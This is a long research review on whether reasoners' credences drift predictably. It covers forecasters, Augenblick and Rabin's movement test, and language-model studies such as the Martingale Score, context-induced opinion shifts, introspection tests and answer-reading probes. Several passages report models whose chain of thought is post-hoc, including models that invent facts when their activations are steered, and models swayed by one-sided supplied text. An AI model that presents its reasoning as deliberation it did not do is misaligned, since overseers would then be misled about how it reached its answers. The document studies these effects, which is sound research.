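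Interest rate forecasters are in a similar position to a person who draws one coin from a bag of biased coins. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time and the person starts by giving heads a 50% chance, their forecasts will be too low on average until they have seen enough tosses. Someone who reads the record afterwards can see this, but the person might equally have drawn a coin that favoured tails. Records from many coins would be needed to show that 50% was a bad starting point, and there has been only one long decline in interest rates since 1980.

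Farmer and colleagues doubt that separate information can explain the errors of professionals, because professionals follow the news constantly and know the relevant data precisely. But Farmer and colleagues chose their simulated forecasters' initial beliefs knowing how interest rates had turned out, so their results show that rational people could have made these errors without establishing that the real forecasters were rational. They set out to explain patterns in average forecasts, so the overreaction Bordalo and colleagues found in individuals needs a further explanation.

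### Beliefs that move too much

Some faults show up in the credences themselves, so an observer can look for them without knowing what evidence the person had. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, start from the idea that a rational person who keeps changing their mind should, on average, be getting closer to certainty. They measure movement by squaring each change in credence and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the credence. This is 0.25 at a credence of 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. For a rational person,

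expected movement = expected reduction in uncertainty

To see why, consider one step from a credence of p to a credence of q. A little algebra gives

movement − reduction = (2p − 1)(p − q)

A rational person whose credence is p expects their later credence q to equal p on average (the martingale property), so the right-hand side averages zero whatever p is. The average is positive if credences tend to drift back towards 0.5 and negative if they tend to drift away from it.

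Suppose someone's credence in a claim goes from 0.5 to 0.8, 0.4, 0.8 and finally 1, when they learn that the claim is true. The changes are 0.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and their squares add up to 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.45. Uncertainty has fallen from 0.25 to zero, so this sum is 0.20 higher than the average for a rational person.

One such path proves nothing, because a rational person will sometimes meet misleading evidence. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of someone watching two coin tosses and hoping for two heads. Their credence in two heads starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, it drops to 0% and the movement is 0.0625. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.3125. The average movement is 0.1875, which equals the initial uncertainty, but no single pair of tosses produces that amount.

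A single path would have to swing much more to count as evidence. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational person who starts at 0.5 and eventually learns the truth has less than a 5% chance of showing movement above about 2.07. The path 0.5, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0 just exceeds this. No single path can show too little movement, because a rational person's confidence can rise in tiny steps, for example as a politician gets through each day of a campaign without a disastrous mistake.

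With many paths, the lucky and unlucky runs of evidence average out. For 200 independent paths that start at 0.5 and end in certainty, the total movement should average 50, whatever the evidence. At least 95% of the time, it will lie between 14.6 and 85.4. If the 200 paths moved 0.45 on average, like the one above, the total would be 90, which is above the upper limit. These limits allow for the worst case, and a test that uses the usual statistical approximations needs fewer paths.

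The movement test and a simple test for average drift detect different faults. Augenblick and Rabin simulated people who overreacted somewhat to every piece of evidence. With 100 paths, the movement test detected the fault 62% of the time and the drift test only 3%, because overreactions in opposite directions cancel. When the simulated people updated correctly but started at 60% instead of 50%, the drift test detected the error 52% of the time and the movement test 6%. The movement test can't detect any error in a step that starts from a belief of exactly 0.5, because 2p − 1 is then zero.

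Augenblick and Rabin then applied the movement test to 593,218 probability estimates that 3,408 volunteers had made for 291 world events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the volunteers' beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Careless reporting could explain some of the excess movement, but it could explain all of it only if the reported estimates differed from the volunteers' real beliefs by an implausibly large amount.

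The excess also persisted in the same people. Among volunteers who made more estimates than average, the correlation between a person's excess movement in the first half of the year and in the second was 0.71. These people could have foreseen from their own earlier estimates that they would keep changing their minds too much.

Workers' expectations about their own wages seem to be far more erratic than frequent forecasters' predictions. *How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025) reports that belief movement in a nationally representative survey was 518% of the reduction in uncertainty. Workers probably have fewer chances to check their expectations, which may explain part of the gap, though the two studies also measured different kinds of belief.

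### How could a reasoner discover its own drift?

A reasoner that forgets everything but its last 20 runs will never reliably find a drift of 0.02, even if it answers a million questions. But it can calculate the average drift and its standard error without remembering every run, if it keeps a count of the runs, a running total of the changes and a running total of their squares. With those three numbers, it will probably notice the drift after several hundred questions.

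These totals don't show whether the first impressions or the final answers are inaccurate. To find out, the reasoner needs to learn which claims were true and compare the proportion of true claims with its average first and final credences. This feedback may take a long time. For example, an economist who makes year-ahead forecasts for 16 quarters gets results from only about four separate years.

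The reasoner also has to decide which cases to group together. Suppose its credence drifts up by 0.04 on legal questions and down by 0.04 on medical ones. If both kinds are equally common, the overall average drift is zero, and the reasoner can't detect either drift, however much data it has, until it separates the two kinds. Once it does, about 100 questions of each kind will put each drift two standard errors from zero. But if it divides 5,000 questions into 100 kinds, each kind has only 50 cases and a standard error of 0.028, and about five will seem to show a drift by chance alone. The reasoner would have to check those patterns against new questions before acting on them.

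Augenblick and Rabin found a possible example of this problem on the baseball website FanGraphs, which estimates each team's chance of winning as a game goes on. Its algorithm looks up how often teams won from similar positions over roughly the previous ten years. In 11,753 games, its estimates moved about 7% less than they should have. They suggest several possible reasons, including changes in the sport over those ten years. They also point out that a narrow definition of "similar" leaves few past games to use, while a broad one can make the algorithm ignore information it used a moment earlier.

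An observer who already has the records can find the pattern and report it to the reasoner. If the reasoner learns that its credence rises by 0.02 on average on a certain kind of question, and has good reason to trust that figure, it can foresee the drift on the next question of that kind. This doesn't mean it could have foreseen the drift on the 5,000 questions used to calculate the figure.

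## Do language models' credences drift as they reason, and who could have predicted it?

Language models are well suited to tests that need thousands of runs. A researcher can ask the same model hundreds of questions, keep each chain of thought (the text it writes while working out an answer) and look for patterns that wouldn't be visible in a single run.

### A slope fitted across many questions

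He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, estimated models' credences before and after each step of reasoning and fitted the line

change in credence = a + M × starting credence

They call the slope M the Martingale Score. Under the martingale property, the average change is zero at every starting credence, so M should be zero apart from chance. Suppose claims that start at 80% rise by 3 points on average and claims that start at 20% fall by 3. The changes differ by 6 points and the starting credences by 60, so M is 0.1. He and colleagues describe a positive M as belief entrenchment, because credences tend to move further in the direction they already lean. When M is negative, credences tend to move back towards the middle.

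The study tested six models on three kinds of question. The models predicted real events listed on the websites Metaculus and Polymarket, considered opinions from ChangeMyView (a Reddit forum where people post their views and invite counterarguments), and decided whether a machine learning conference should accept papers, given the abstracts and reviews. Each model worked under three conditions: with no special instructions, with a prompt to be critical of its prior opinion, and with a prompt to argue only for that opinion.

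This gives 54 combinations of model, question type and prompt. When the models reasoned in a chain of thought, M was positive in 51 of them, and significantly so at the 5% level in 48. These are the scores with no special instructions:

| Model | Forecasting | ChangeMyView | Paper review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
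| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 |

Across all three prompts, He and colleagues report averages of 0.037 for forecasting, 0.103 for ChangeMyView and 0.086 for paper review. (The last figure seems to average the sizes of the scores and ignore their signs. With the signs, the 18 scores average 0.057.)

Each score describes a single step of reasoning. With a slope of 0.037, the gap between claims at 80% and claims at 20% widens by about 2 points per step. If the slope stayed the same and the midpoint stayed at 50%, claims that started at 80% would average 93% after ten steps. With a slope of 0.103, they would reach 100% after about five steps, so a slope that steep can't last through a long chain of thought.

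The researchers also had each model debate a copy of itself. In forecasting, 12 of the 18 debate scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero. In paper review, all 18 were positive.

### Whose credence is it?

The credences in this study came from a judge model, usually GPT-4o, which read each chain of thought and assigned a probability after every step. He et al. used a judge because they considered models' self-reported confidence unreliable. GPT-4o's probabilities correlated at 0.75 to 0.78 with those of other judge models, and at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two human evaluators. This is good agreement about how likely a claim is, but it is weaker evidence that judges would agree about changes of two or three points.

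The judge, GPT-4o, was instructed to give its own assessment "as an independent third-party observer", including its initial belief before the first step. So the starting credence in the regression may be GPT-4o's rather than that of the model doing the reasoning. Some of the drift could then be in GPT-4o's beliefs as it reads the reasoning. That can't explain all of the drift, because GPT-4o also scored 0.067 and 0.073 outside forecasting when it judged its own reasoning.

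The prompt to argue only for an existing belief should raise M, and in forecasting it did so for five of the six models. But in paper review it produced the only three negative scores in the 54. One possible explanation is that a model argued for its own view of a paper when the judge had started with the opposite view, which would have moved the judge's credence against its starting point. The study doesn't test this.

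The judge also saw the whole chain of thought before filling in any of the probabilities. It was told to base each one only on the steps up to that point, but knowing how the reasoning ended may have influenced the earlier figures. This could produce a positive M even for a perfectly rational reasoner. Suppose the reasoner's starting credences have a standard deviation of 20 points, its changes have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the two are unrelated. If the judge shifts each starting figure a fifth of the way towards the later one, M is about 0.04, slightly more than the forecasting average. Judges who read one step at a time could not be influenced by later steps in this way.

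Random error in the starting figure lowers M, as typos could in the forecasters' surveys, because a starting figure recorded too high makes the next change look too low. If the starting credences are spread as before, random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points would give a perfectly rational reasoner a score of −0.2. So such errors can't explain the positive scores, and correcting for them would make the scores larger.

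### A timid start

Even with perfect measurements, a positive slope can occur without bad reasoning. Suppose a model is too cautious at first, so that 62% of the claims it starts at 60% are true, and 38% of those it starts at 40% are true. It then reasons perfectly and learns the truth about every claim. Its credences rise by 2 points on average in the first group and fall by 2 in the second, so M is 4/20, or 0.2. This is nearly twice the average score for ChangeMyView.

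A stubborn model could get the same score by starting with accurate credences and making them more extreme as it reasons. Accuracy distinguishes the two models, since reasoning improves it in the timid model and reduces it in the stubborn one.

He and colleagues compared M with accuracy where they could, using the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between a credence and the outcome, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In forecasting, the combinations of model and prompt with an M near zero scored slightly below 0.25, while those with an M around 0.04 did worse than 0.25. A larger M was still linked to lower accuracy when the researchers controlled for the model, the prompt, the type of question and whether the model reasoned alone or in debate.

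We would not expect this link from a timid start alone, so it is some evidence that entrenchment harms forecasts. It is weaker evidence that M measures how much harm. The comparison uses the absolute value of M, so it doesn't distinguish stubbornness from overreaction. The prompt to argue for one side is the closest thing to an experiment, but it also forbids mentioning opposing arguments, which could reduce accuracy by itself. For paper review, the researchers say they did not demonstrate a link with accuracy, possibly because acceptance decisions are unreliable. ChangeMyView has no correct answers to compare with.

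They also found that credences moved slightly towards the truth on average. The models may therefore have been both timid and stubborn, but we can't determine the proportions from M alone.

### Drift that the slope misses

M can be zero even when credences drift. If every credence rises by 5 points, the fitted line is flat and M is zero. The 5 points appear only in the constant a, which isn't part of the score. M would also be zero if credences of 10% and 90% rose by equal amounts while credences of 50% fell. M can also miss predictable drift that depends on something other than the starting credence, such as which side's arguments the reasoner writes down first.

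M can also be positive when there is no drift overall. If the timid model starts equal numbers of claims at 60% and 40%, the rises and falls cancel, leaving drift only within each group. He and colleagues' positive scores therefore don't show that the models became more confident, on average, that the claims put to them were true.

### What would the model need to know?

Predicting the next change from this line requires the starting credence and the values of a and M. The model has a starting credence, or at least could be asked for one. But a and M come from comparing many questions, and a model that starts each conversation afresh has no record of earlier questions.

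A single chain of thought would be far too short to estimate M. If credences before each step have a standard deviation of 20 points and the changes have a standard deviation of 10 points, a slope of 0.037 would reach two standard errors only after about 730 independent steps. Unless the model can predict its conclusions in some other way, only an outside observer can detect this drift, as with the pattern in most economic forecasters' errors.

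Suppose the researchers tell the model what they found. If its starting credences are timid, it should make them more extreme right away. If its reasoning is stubborn, it should keep its starting credences and discount the confidence it builds up later. The model can't tell from M alone which correction to make. In Briggs's Distorted Reflection, the foreseen drift equals D only if the later credence is at fault. For a timid model, D is zero and the present credence has to change.

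### Newer models and fresh data

DeepSeek R1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, was significantly less prone to entrenchment than the other models, though He and colleagues did not study such models systematically. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models of this kind, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* and found the opposite pattern.

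Five models searched for the best protein, catalyst or set of reaction conditions in seven collections of experimental data. At each turn, a model saw the results so far and chose a batch of new experiments, and the researchers looked up the results in a table. A judge read the model's reasoning and estimated the probability the model gave to each option, such as each possible ligand in a reaction, being part of the best combination. The researchers also inferred these probabilities from the experiments the model chose. The two sets of estimates agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.76 across 13,484 passages of reasoning.

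Even after Akke and colleagues corrected M for random error in the starting credence, it was negative at every turn, whether the prompt gave full chemical names, only chemical properties or no chemistry at all. They conclude that the models overreact to new data. They reached the same conclusion with Augenblick and Rabin's test of excess movement, but this is hardly independent evidence. When credences in a set of options always sum to 100%, excess movement per option, before any correction for error, equals −2 × M × the variance of the starting credences, so it is positive whenever M is negative.

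The two studies may be compatible. The models that He and colleagues tested received all their information at the start and then reasoned about it, whereas these models received new results between turns. A model could reinforce its own opinion when reasoning without new information and still abandon that opinion too quickly when it receives new data.

An overconfident start makes M negative, just as a timid one makes it positive. Suppose a model starts by giving certain ligands a 60% chance of being in the best combination, when only 40% of them are. Even a perfect response to the data would then lower those credences by 20 points on average. This fits the finding that credences moved most after the first batch, when the models went from relying on background knowledge to relying on data, and that later changes were closer to a rational agent's. Some of what looks like overreaction may therefore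 be a sound response to data by models that started out overconfident. But M stayed negative in later turns, so this may not be the whole explanation.

The researchers could predict the direction of these changes because they had records of 1,350 searches. A model in the middle of one search had access to its earlier choices and their results, but not to the other searches. By the tenth batch it might have detected that its early favourites had done badly, but this information was not available when it chose the first batch, when the correction would have helped most.

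### Adding to a list of coin tosses

Researchers had tested language models for the martingale property before anyone fitted a slope to the models' reasoning. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) showed models a series of simulated coin tosses and had them continue it. The models ranged from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral to GPT-4.

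Suppose a model is given 50 coin tosses, assigns heads a 30% chance on the next one, and then generates 25 more. The generated tosses add no information about the coin. They may change the model's credence on a particular run, because a chance streak of heads looks like evidence, but its average credence in heads over many runs should still be 30%. The researchers call a violation an introspective hallucination, because the model's average prediction changes in response to nothing but its own output.

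With 25 made-up tosses, most models passed, although GPT-4 failed for coins that landed heads 30% or 50% of the time. Failures were more common with 100 tosses. The researchers point out that small failures accumulate over a long series. If a model had a 1% chance of failing at each toss, it would fail at least once in 22% of series of 25 tosses and in 63% of series of 100. They found clearer violations when the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, where only GPT-3.5 passed the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a task about patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

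An observer could predict such a drift by running the model many times and averaging the results. The observer needs no facts about the coin and no access to the model's internals. In principle, the model's own probabilities determine this average, but a model writing one series, much like the person with the pencil, would have to work it out over all the series it might have written.

### Giving the same answer a hundred times

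In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to multiple-choice questions. They instructed Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to treat its uncertainty about a question as a probability distribution and list 100 random answers drawn from it, one letter per line. They read the model's exact probabilities for the options before each letter, so they didn't need a judge.

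On a commonsense question, the average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. The drift violates the martingale property, because each answer is only a random draw from probabilities the model already has. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the settling doesn't prove that the later answers obey the property.

They reduced the drift in two ways. One was to start the list with a few answers the model had given when asked the question separately in the normal way. The other was to fine-tune the model so that its early probabilities matched its later ones. Both methods worked on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, and worked best together.

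A model that only lists random answers isn't deliberating, because it doesn't work through an argument, check a calculation or consider an objection between one letter and the next. It learns no more about which answer is right than a person would by tossing a coin to choose between two answers and writing down the results. When someone deliberates, their later credence may be better informed than their earlier one, so a change might be an improvement even if an outsider could foresee it. That doesn't justify a change in credence when the model is only listing random answers. However, the probability the model gives to the next letter may not be its credence that the letter is correct. It may partly reflect the model's expectations about how a random list should look.

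The accuracy results suggest that it does. Kim and colleagues treat the settled distribution as an estimate of the model's "true" belief, but for Llama-3.1-8B without the added answers, it was much less accurate than a direct reply:

| Method | Commonsense questions | Science questions | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking once, directly | 78.0% | 80.5% | 61.2% |
| Long list, no added answers | 50.0% | 62.6% | 46.0% |
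| Long list, five added answers | 78.0% | 80.7% | 61.2% |

An observer who foresees the drift in an unaided list therefore shouldn't advise the model to adopt its later probabilities now, because they are worse than its current ones, as with the person about to take LSQ. The added answers seem to help by reminding the model of its direct replies.

The fine-tuning makes the model immediately give roughly the probability that an observer could have predicted from many long lists. It rewards agreement between early and late probabilities, whether or not they are correct, so it can remove drift without making the model more accurate. The effect on calibration (how well stated probabilities match the rate of correct answers) was mixed. On the commonsense questions, adding five answers to the list reduced the drift but increased the average calibration error from 0.13 to 0.20. Adding fine-tuning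 as well lowered the error to 0.07, compared with 0.11 for asking directly.

The original model could not readily have foreseen the drift before it wrote the list, because it would have had to sample many lists and average the results. The researchers could do this with two graphics cards. They had the same model and question, so their advantage was computing power and the records it produced.

### Changing sides after a long conversation

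In everyday use, a model's context (its input text) may fill up with arguments and documents that someone else has chosen. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects a model's opinions. They asked models to choose between two opposing statements, had them debate, read or do research, and then asked again.

After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and whether to answer risky requests, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its answers and Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9%. When the other model tried to persuade GPT-5 by giving it relevant information, GPT-5 changed 72.7%. Reading long texts by or about political figures changed 13.5% of GPT-5's answers to 51 political questions and 27.2% of Grok 4's. When GPT-5 did its own online research, it changed only 1.7% of its answers, perhaps because the research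 tool collected short excerpts and summaries instead of whole books.

These figures measure how often models changed their answers, not how much their credences changed. A model that moves from 51% to 49% switches sides, while one that moves from 99% to 51% doesn't. Switches in opposite directions also both add to the rate, but they cancel in an average of the changes. In the debates, Geng and colleagues also measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, and GPT-5 moved an average of 29 points away from its initial position. That is closer to a measure of drift, though agreeing with a moral view isn't quite the same as thinking a factual claim probable.

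Whoever supplied the text could predict the direction of the drift. Reading moved the models' stated opinions towards the politics of the source, so someone about to give a model a conservative book could expect more conservative answers. In a debate, the opponent could predict the direction from the side it was arguing. The model could foresee it too, if it had information about what text it would be given and how it usually responds. It should then make the same allowance that Demski's listener makes for a clever arguer.

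That may not be easy for a model. In one test, the researchers masked the 200 sentences most closely related to each political question, and Grok 4 still changed 90% of its answers after reading conservative texts. Masking had no consistent effect on the models they tested, which suggests the models were responding more to a text's general tone or outlook than to specific arguments. A reader who discounted each argument for being one-sided would miss much of that influence.

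A model that doesn't know whether it will get a conservative or a progressive book can't use the book to predict which way its answers will shift. Its expected change would be zero if both kinds were equally likely and had equal and opposite effects, but the effects on GPT-5 were unequal. It initially gave conservative answers to 21.6% of the questions, and that share rose by 7.2 percentage points after conservative texts but fell by only 1.4 after progressive ones, probably because its answers had more room to move to the right. Choosing the book by coin toss would therefore have moved GPT-5 about 3 points to the right on average. Someone could have predicted this only after seeing how GPT-5 responded to both kinds of book.

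## Can a model foresee its own conclusions better than an outsider can?

A model in the middle of a single run can't compare many runs, as the researchers who found these drifts could, but it might not need to. People often know they will turn down an invitation before they have thought of a reason, and without consulting a record of past refusals. A language model with a similar ability could foresee some of its own drift on the first day, without any record.

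Privileged access is a system's ability to learn about itself more reliably than an outsider with equal or fewer resources could. A model could foresee a drift without it by using information available to outsiders, such as a published figure for how far its credence usually rises. But a model with no such figure and no records may have to rely on introspection.

### Two models predict one

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025) tests for privileged access by having two models predict how one of them, M1, would behave. For example, M1 might have to name the next country after "Laos, Peru, Fiji". In a separate conversation, the researchers describe that prompt to M1 and ask for the second character of the reply it would have given. If M1 would have replied "Togo", the right answer is "o". The researchers also ask whether M1 would have given an even number or picked the more profitable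 option in response to other prompts.

The researchers fine-tuned M1 on 30,000 such questions with the correct answers, and another model, M2, on the same number of examples of M1's behaviour. Both then predicted M1's behaviour on new kinds of task, without writing out any reasoning. If M1 merely generalised from its training examples, M2 should have predicted M1's behaviour about as well.

The models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time and Llama predicted it correctly 36.6% of the time, so a difference in general ability can't explain both gaps. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour didn't help much, as its accuracy levelled off at 35.2% after 10,000 examples. For GPT-3.5, though,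 the advantage of predicting itself was less than one percentage point.

In a second experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 replies from another model, without training it to predict its new behaviour. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. An outsider with only the old records would have kept predicting the old behaviour.

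Binder and colleagues suspect that M1 simulates itself, working out the reply internally and then picking out the second character. This could work for a reply of a word or two, but the models failed to predict features of longer replies, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. They also couldn't detect biases in their own answers, and the training didn't consistently help on other tests of self-knowledge.

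A language model runs its whole network once for every token (a word or part of a word) it writes, so a conclusion reached through a 5,000-token chain of thought may depend on 5,000 runs, each building on the last. A model that has to forecast the conclusion immediately gets only a few runs. Unless it finds a shortcut, it is like a person who can't tell whether a 40-digit number is prime without doing the division.

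### A near-twin as the outsider

M1 and M2 differed in their training as well as in their access to M1, so they may have generalised differently from the same 30,000 examples. M1's generalisations may fit its own behaviour better even without introspection.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tried to rule this out with 21 open models, which they did not fine-tune. They took pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, measured which sentence each model gave the higher probability, and then asked the model which was better English. If a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model, such as a copy trained from a different random starting point.

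They found no such advantage. The more alike two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's probabilities, but being the same model added nothing. Even within a single model, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, on choosing the next word, gave the same result. The researchers note that this is a null result and that larger or closed models might do better. The objection also doesn't easily explain why GPT-4o's predictions followed a change in its behaviour that nobody had told it about.

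*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results for models without special training. Its test suite, Introspect-Bench, includes tasks such as predicting the fifth word of a reply. Models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). The researchers report no adjustment for how similar the models were, so the near-twin objection applies here too.

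One of their tasks comes close to asking a model to foresee its own drift. A model reasons ten times about an ethical dilemma with two possible actions, which gives an average probability of choosing each one. In separate runs, it predicts what it would choose after reasoning, but without doing the reasoning. In others, it answers the dilemma at once, which the researchers call its gut response. For GPT-5.2, the predictions were much closer to the reasoned choices than the gut responses were. If the gut response is the model's present opinion, the model could apparently foresee part of the change that reasoning would bring.

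This result is hard to interpret because closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. If a model chooses action A in 80% of its reasoned runs, a prediction of 99% gets a penalty of 0.43 and a prediction of 60% gets only 0.09, although both are about 20 points off. GPT-5.2 might therefore have done well without knowing where its reasoning would lead on any particular dilemma, just by making its predictions more cautious than its gut response, which an outsider could also do.

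The researchers also looked inside another model, Qwen3-32B, and found that asking it for a prediction spread its attention over more of the text. They conjecture that this leads to a broader and more careful analysis. If so, the model may have been giving a better first answer rather than forecasting a later one.

### Privileged compared with whom?

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan (2025) propose a "lightweight" conception of introspection, under which a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the description. In their example, a model uses a sentence it has just written to work out its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks each word.

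In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can correctly report that they have a fever, and the fever caused the report, but anyone else in the room could have read the same thermometer. The paper therefore requires introspection to involve a process that gives the model information about its internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less, and without special knowledge of the situation.

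They then asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and judge whether their own sampling temperature was high or low. Some prompts asked for a factual sentence and some for a crazy one. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. Other models judging the same sentences did no worse than the model that had written them, and neither did better than chance.

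A model's forecast of its own conclusion can go wrong in the same way. For example, a model might expect to answer "no" because questions with that wording usually have the answer "no", which is a clue any reader could use.

Without the condition about computation, an outsider could run a copy of the model to the end of its reasoning, and no forecast could beat the result. The model could also finish reasoning, but it would then have reached its conclusion instead of foreseeing it.

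In *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) use a different definition, under which a model has strict privileged access to a quantity if it can access it through its internal states while an observer who sees only its input and output text cannot. They tested whether four models could control such a quantity. Each model repeated one fixed sentence for 50 turns and after each turn received a score calculated from its internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. It had to raise the score without knowing what the score measured. Some models showed small effects on some datasets, but none could control the score reliably. This is only indirect evidence about foresight, because a model might be able to read a state that it can't control.

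An observer who can see the activations doesn't count as a rival under Aoki and colleagues' definition, but does under Song and colleagues' if the method takes little enough computation, and reading activations can take very little.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a quantity from a model's internal activations. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained probes to predict a model's final answer to a yes-or-no question from its activations just before it began to reason. They tested five small models on four tasks. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 7B:

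| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe's score (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 75.2% | 87.0% | 1.000 |
| Judging social behaviour | 87.0% | 86.4% | 0.998 |
| Judging claims about sport | 79.6% | 87.0% | 0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 78.4% | 88.6% | 0.778 |

The AUC is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random case that ends in "yes" than to a random case that ends in "no", so guessing would give 0.5. Across the five models, the probes did worst on logical deduction, with AUCs from 0.69 to 0.88. The conclusion was therefore hardest to foresee on the task where reasoning generally helped most.

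The anachronisms are more interesting for the question of drift. Reasoning raised accuracy by nearly 12 points, which means that the immediate answers can have matched the reasoned ones in at most about 88% of cases. Yet the probe separated the eventual "yes" and "no" answers almost perfectly. The activations seem to have held something about the conclusion that the immediate answer didn't express. (A duller possibility is that the immediate answers leaned too far towards "yes" or towards "no", and reasoning corrected the lean.)

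The activations also influenced the conclusion. When Cox and colleagues shifted them in the probe's "yes" or "no" direction during the reasoning, the answer often flipped, and the model sometimes invented facts to support the new answer, such as Lionel Messi being a basketball player. But the reasoning could still change the answer. On the anachronism questions, replacing it with a misleading version changed more than half of the answers in every model.

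A probe can also predict whether the final answer will be right. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, gave two small models 1,500 mathematics problems, half easy and half hard. After four tokens of reasoning, a probe predicted success with an AUC of 0.84. Predictions based on the length of the text and the model's uncertainty about the next word reached an AUC of at most 0.59, at eight tokens.

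Much of the probe's performance may come from information about the problem rather than about the model. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so an observer who knew only which group a problem belonged to would score about 0.77. Within the two groups, the probe still scored 0.77 and 0.72, well above chance. David also stopped every answer at 512 tokens, so the probe may partly have been detecting which problems need a long solution.

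*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tracked the answer through the whole chain of thought in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. It compared three ways of predicting the answer partway through. The first was a probe that combines activations from all the text so far. Ordinary probes, which look at one token at a time, did little better than chance. The second was to interrupt the model and make it answer immediately. The third was to have a separate model read the text and report whether the reasoning had settled on an answer.

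On MMLU, a broad test that mostly requires recall, the probe and the interrupted model usually gave the final answer from the start, long before the reader could find it in the text. In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 chains of thought, the probe assigned the final answer a probability of at least 90% throughout. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative because the text reads like deliberation but the answer hardly changes. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually together. The answer seems to have built up step by step, so an observer could have foreseen little.

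### What else might a probe be picking up?

Suppose a model is about to write "Maple" in its chain of thought as an answer to consider. Its activations must already contain the word, so a probe trained to read the final answer might succeed only by detecting the upcoming word.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) separated the two possibilities with artificial puzzles in which a model considers several candidates. At the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, a probe trained to read the next candidate was right 96.6% of the time for Qwen3.5-4B. A probe of the same design, trained to read the final answer, was right 22.1% of the time, barely above the 18.6% expected from guessing. The final answer became readable only as the model was about to state it. Accuracy in reading the final answer was 18% sixteen tokens before the conclusion first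 named it, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before.

This doesn't overturn the results on easy questions. When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with a probe that could draw on all the text so far, they could read the final answer much more easily than the next candidate answer. They don't know whether the model, the questions or the probe made the difference. In one of DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought, the text also went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence in one of them stayed above 90%, which is hard to explain if the probe was only detecting the word about to be written.

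Interrupting a model partway through its reasoning has a different weakness, because a small model's answer may come from the last thing it wrote rather than from anything it had settled on. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models correct working for arithmetic problems followed by a wrong final line. Qwen 2.5 7B then got none of the answers right and Mistral 7B got 2%, because they almost always repeated the answer in that line, while Qwen 2.5 32B still got 94%. In separate tests, Garcia found that models writing their own solutions had fixed on an answer early less than 5% of the time.

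The evidence suggests that outsiders can often foresee the answer to an easy question but rarely the answer to a hard one. This ability is of limited use, because an easy question usually leaves little room for a change of mind. In the 215 chains of thought where the probe stayed above 90%, the model would also have given much the same answer if interrupted at the start. If that answer reflects its credence, the credence was already settled and only the text lagged behind. A judge who estimates credences from the text, as in the work on the Martingale Score, could have mistaken that lag for drift.

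### Where does the reasoner end?

The difficult cases lie in between, where an observer can read a conclusion from the model's activations before the model would give it. Suppose a model's immediate credence in a claim is 60% and its credence after reasoning will average 90%. A probe can predict the 90% from the activations before the reasoning starts, but when asked to forecast its later credence, the model answers 60%. Whether the model could have foreseen the 30-point drift with its own resources depends on which parts of the system we count as the reasoner.

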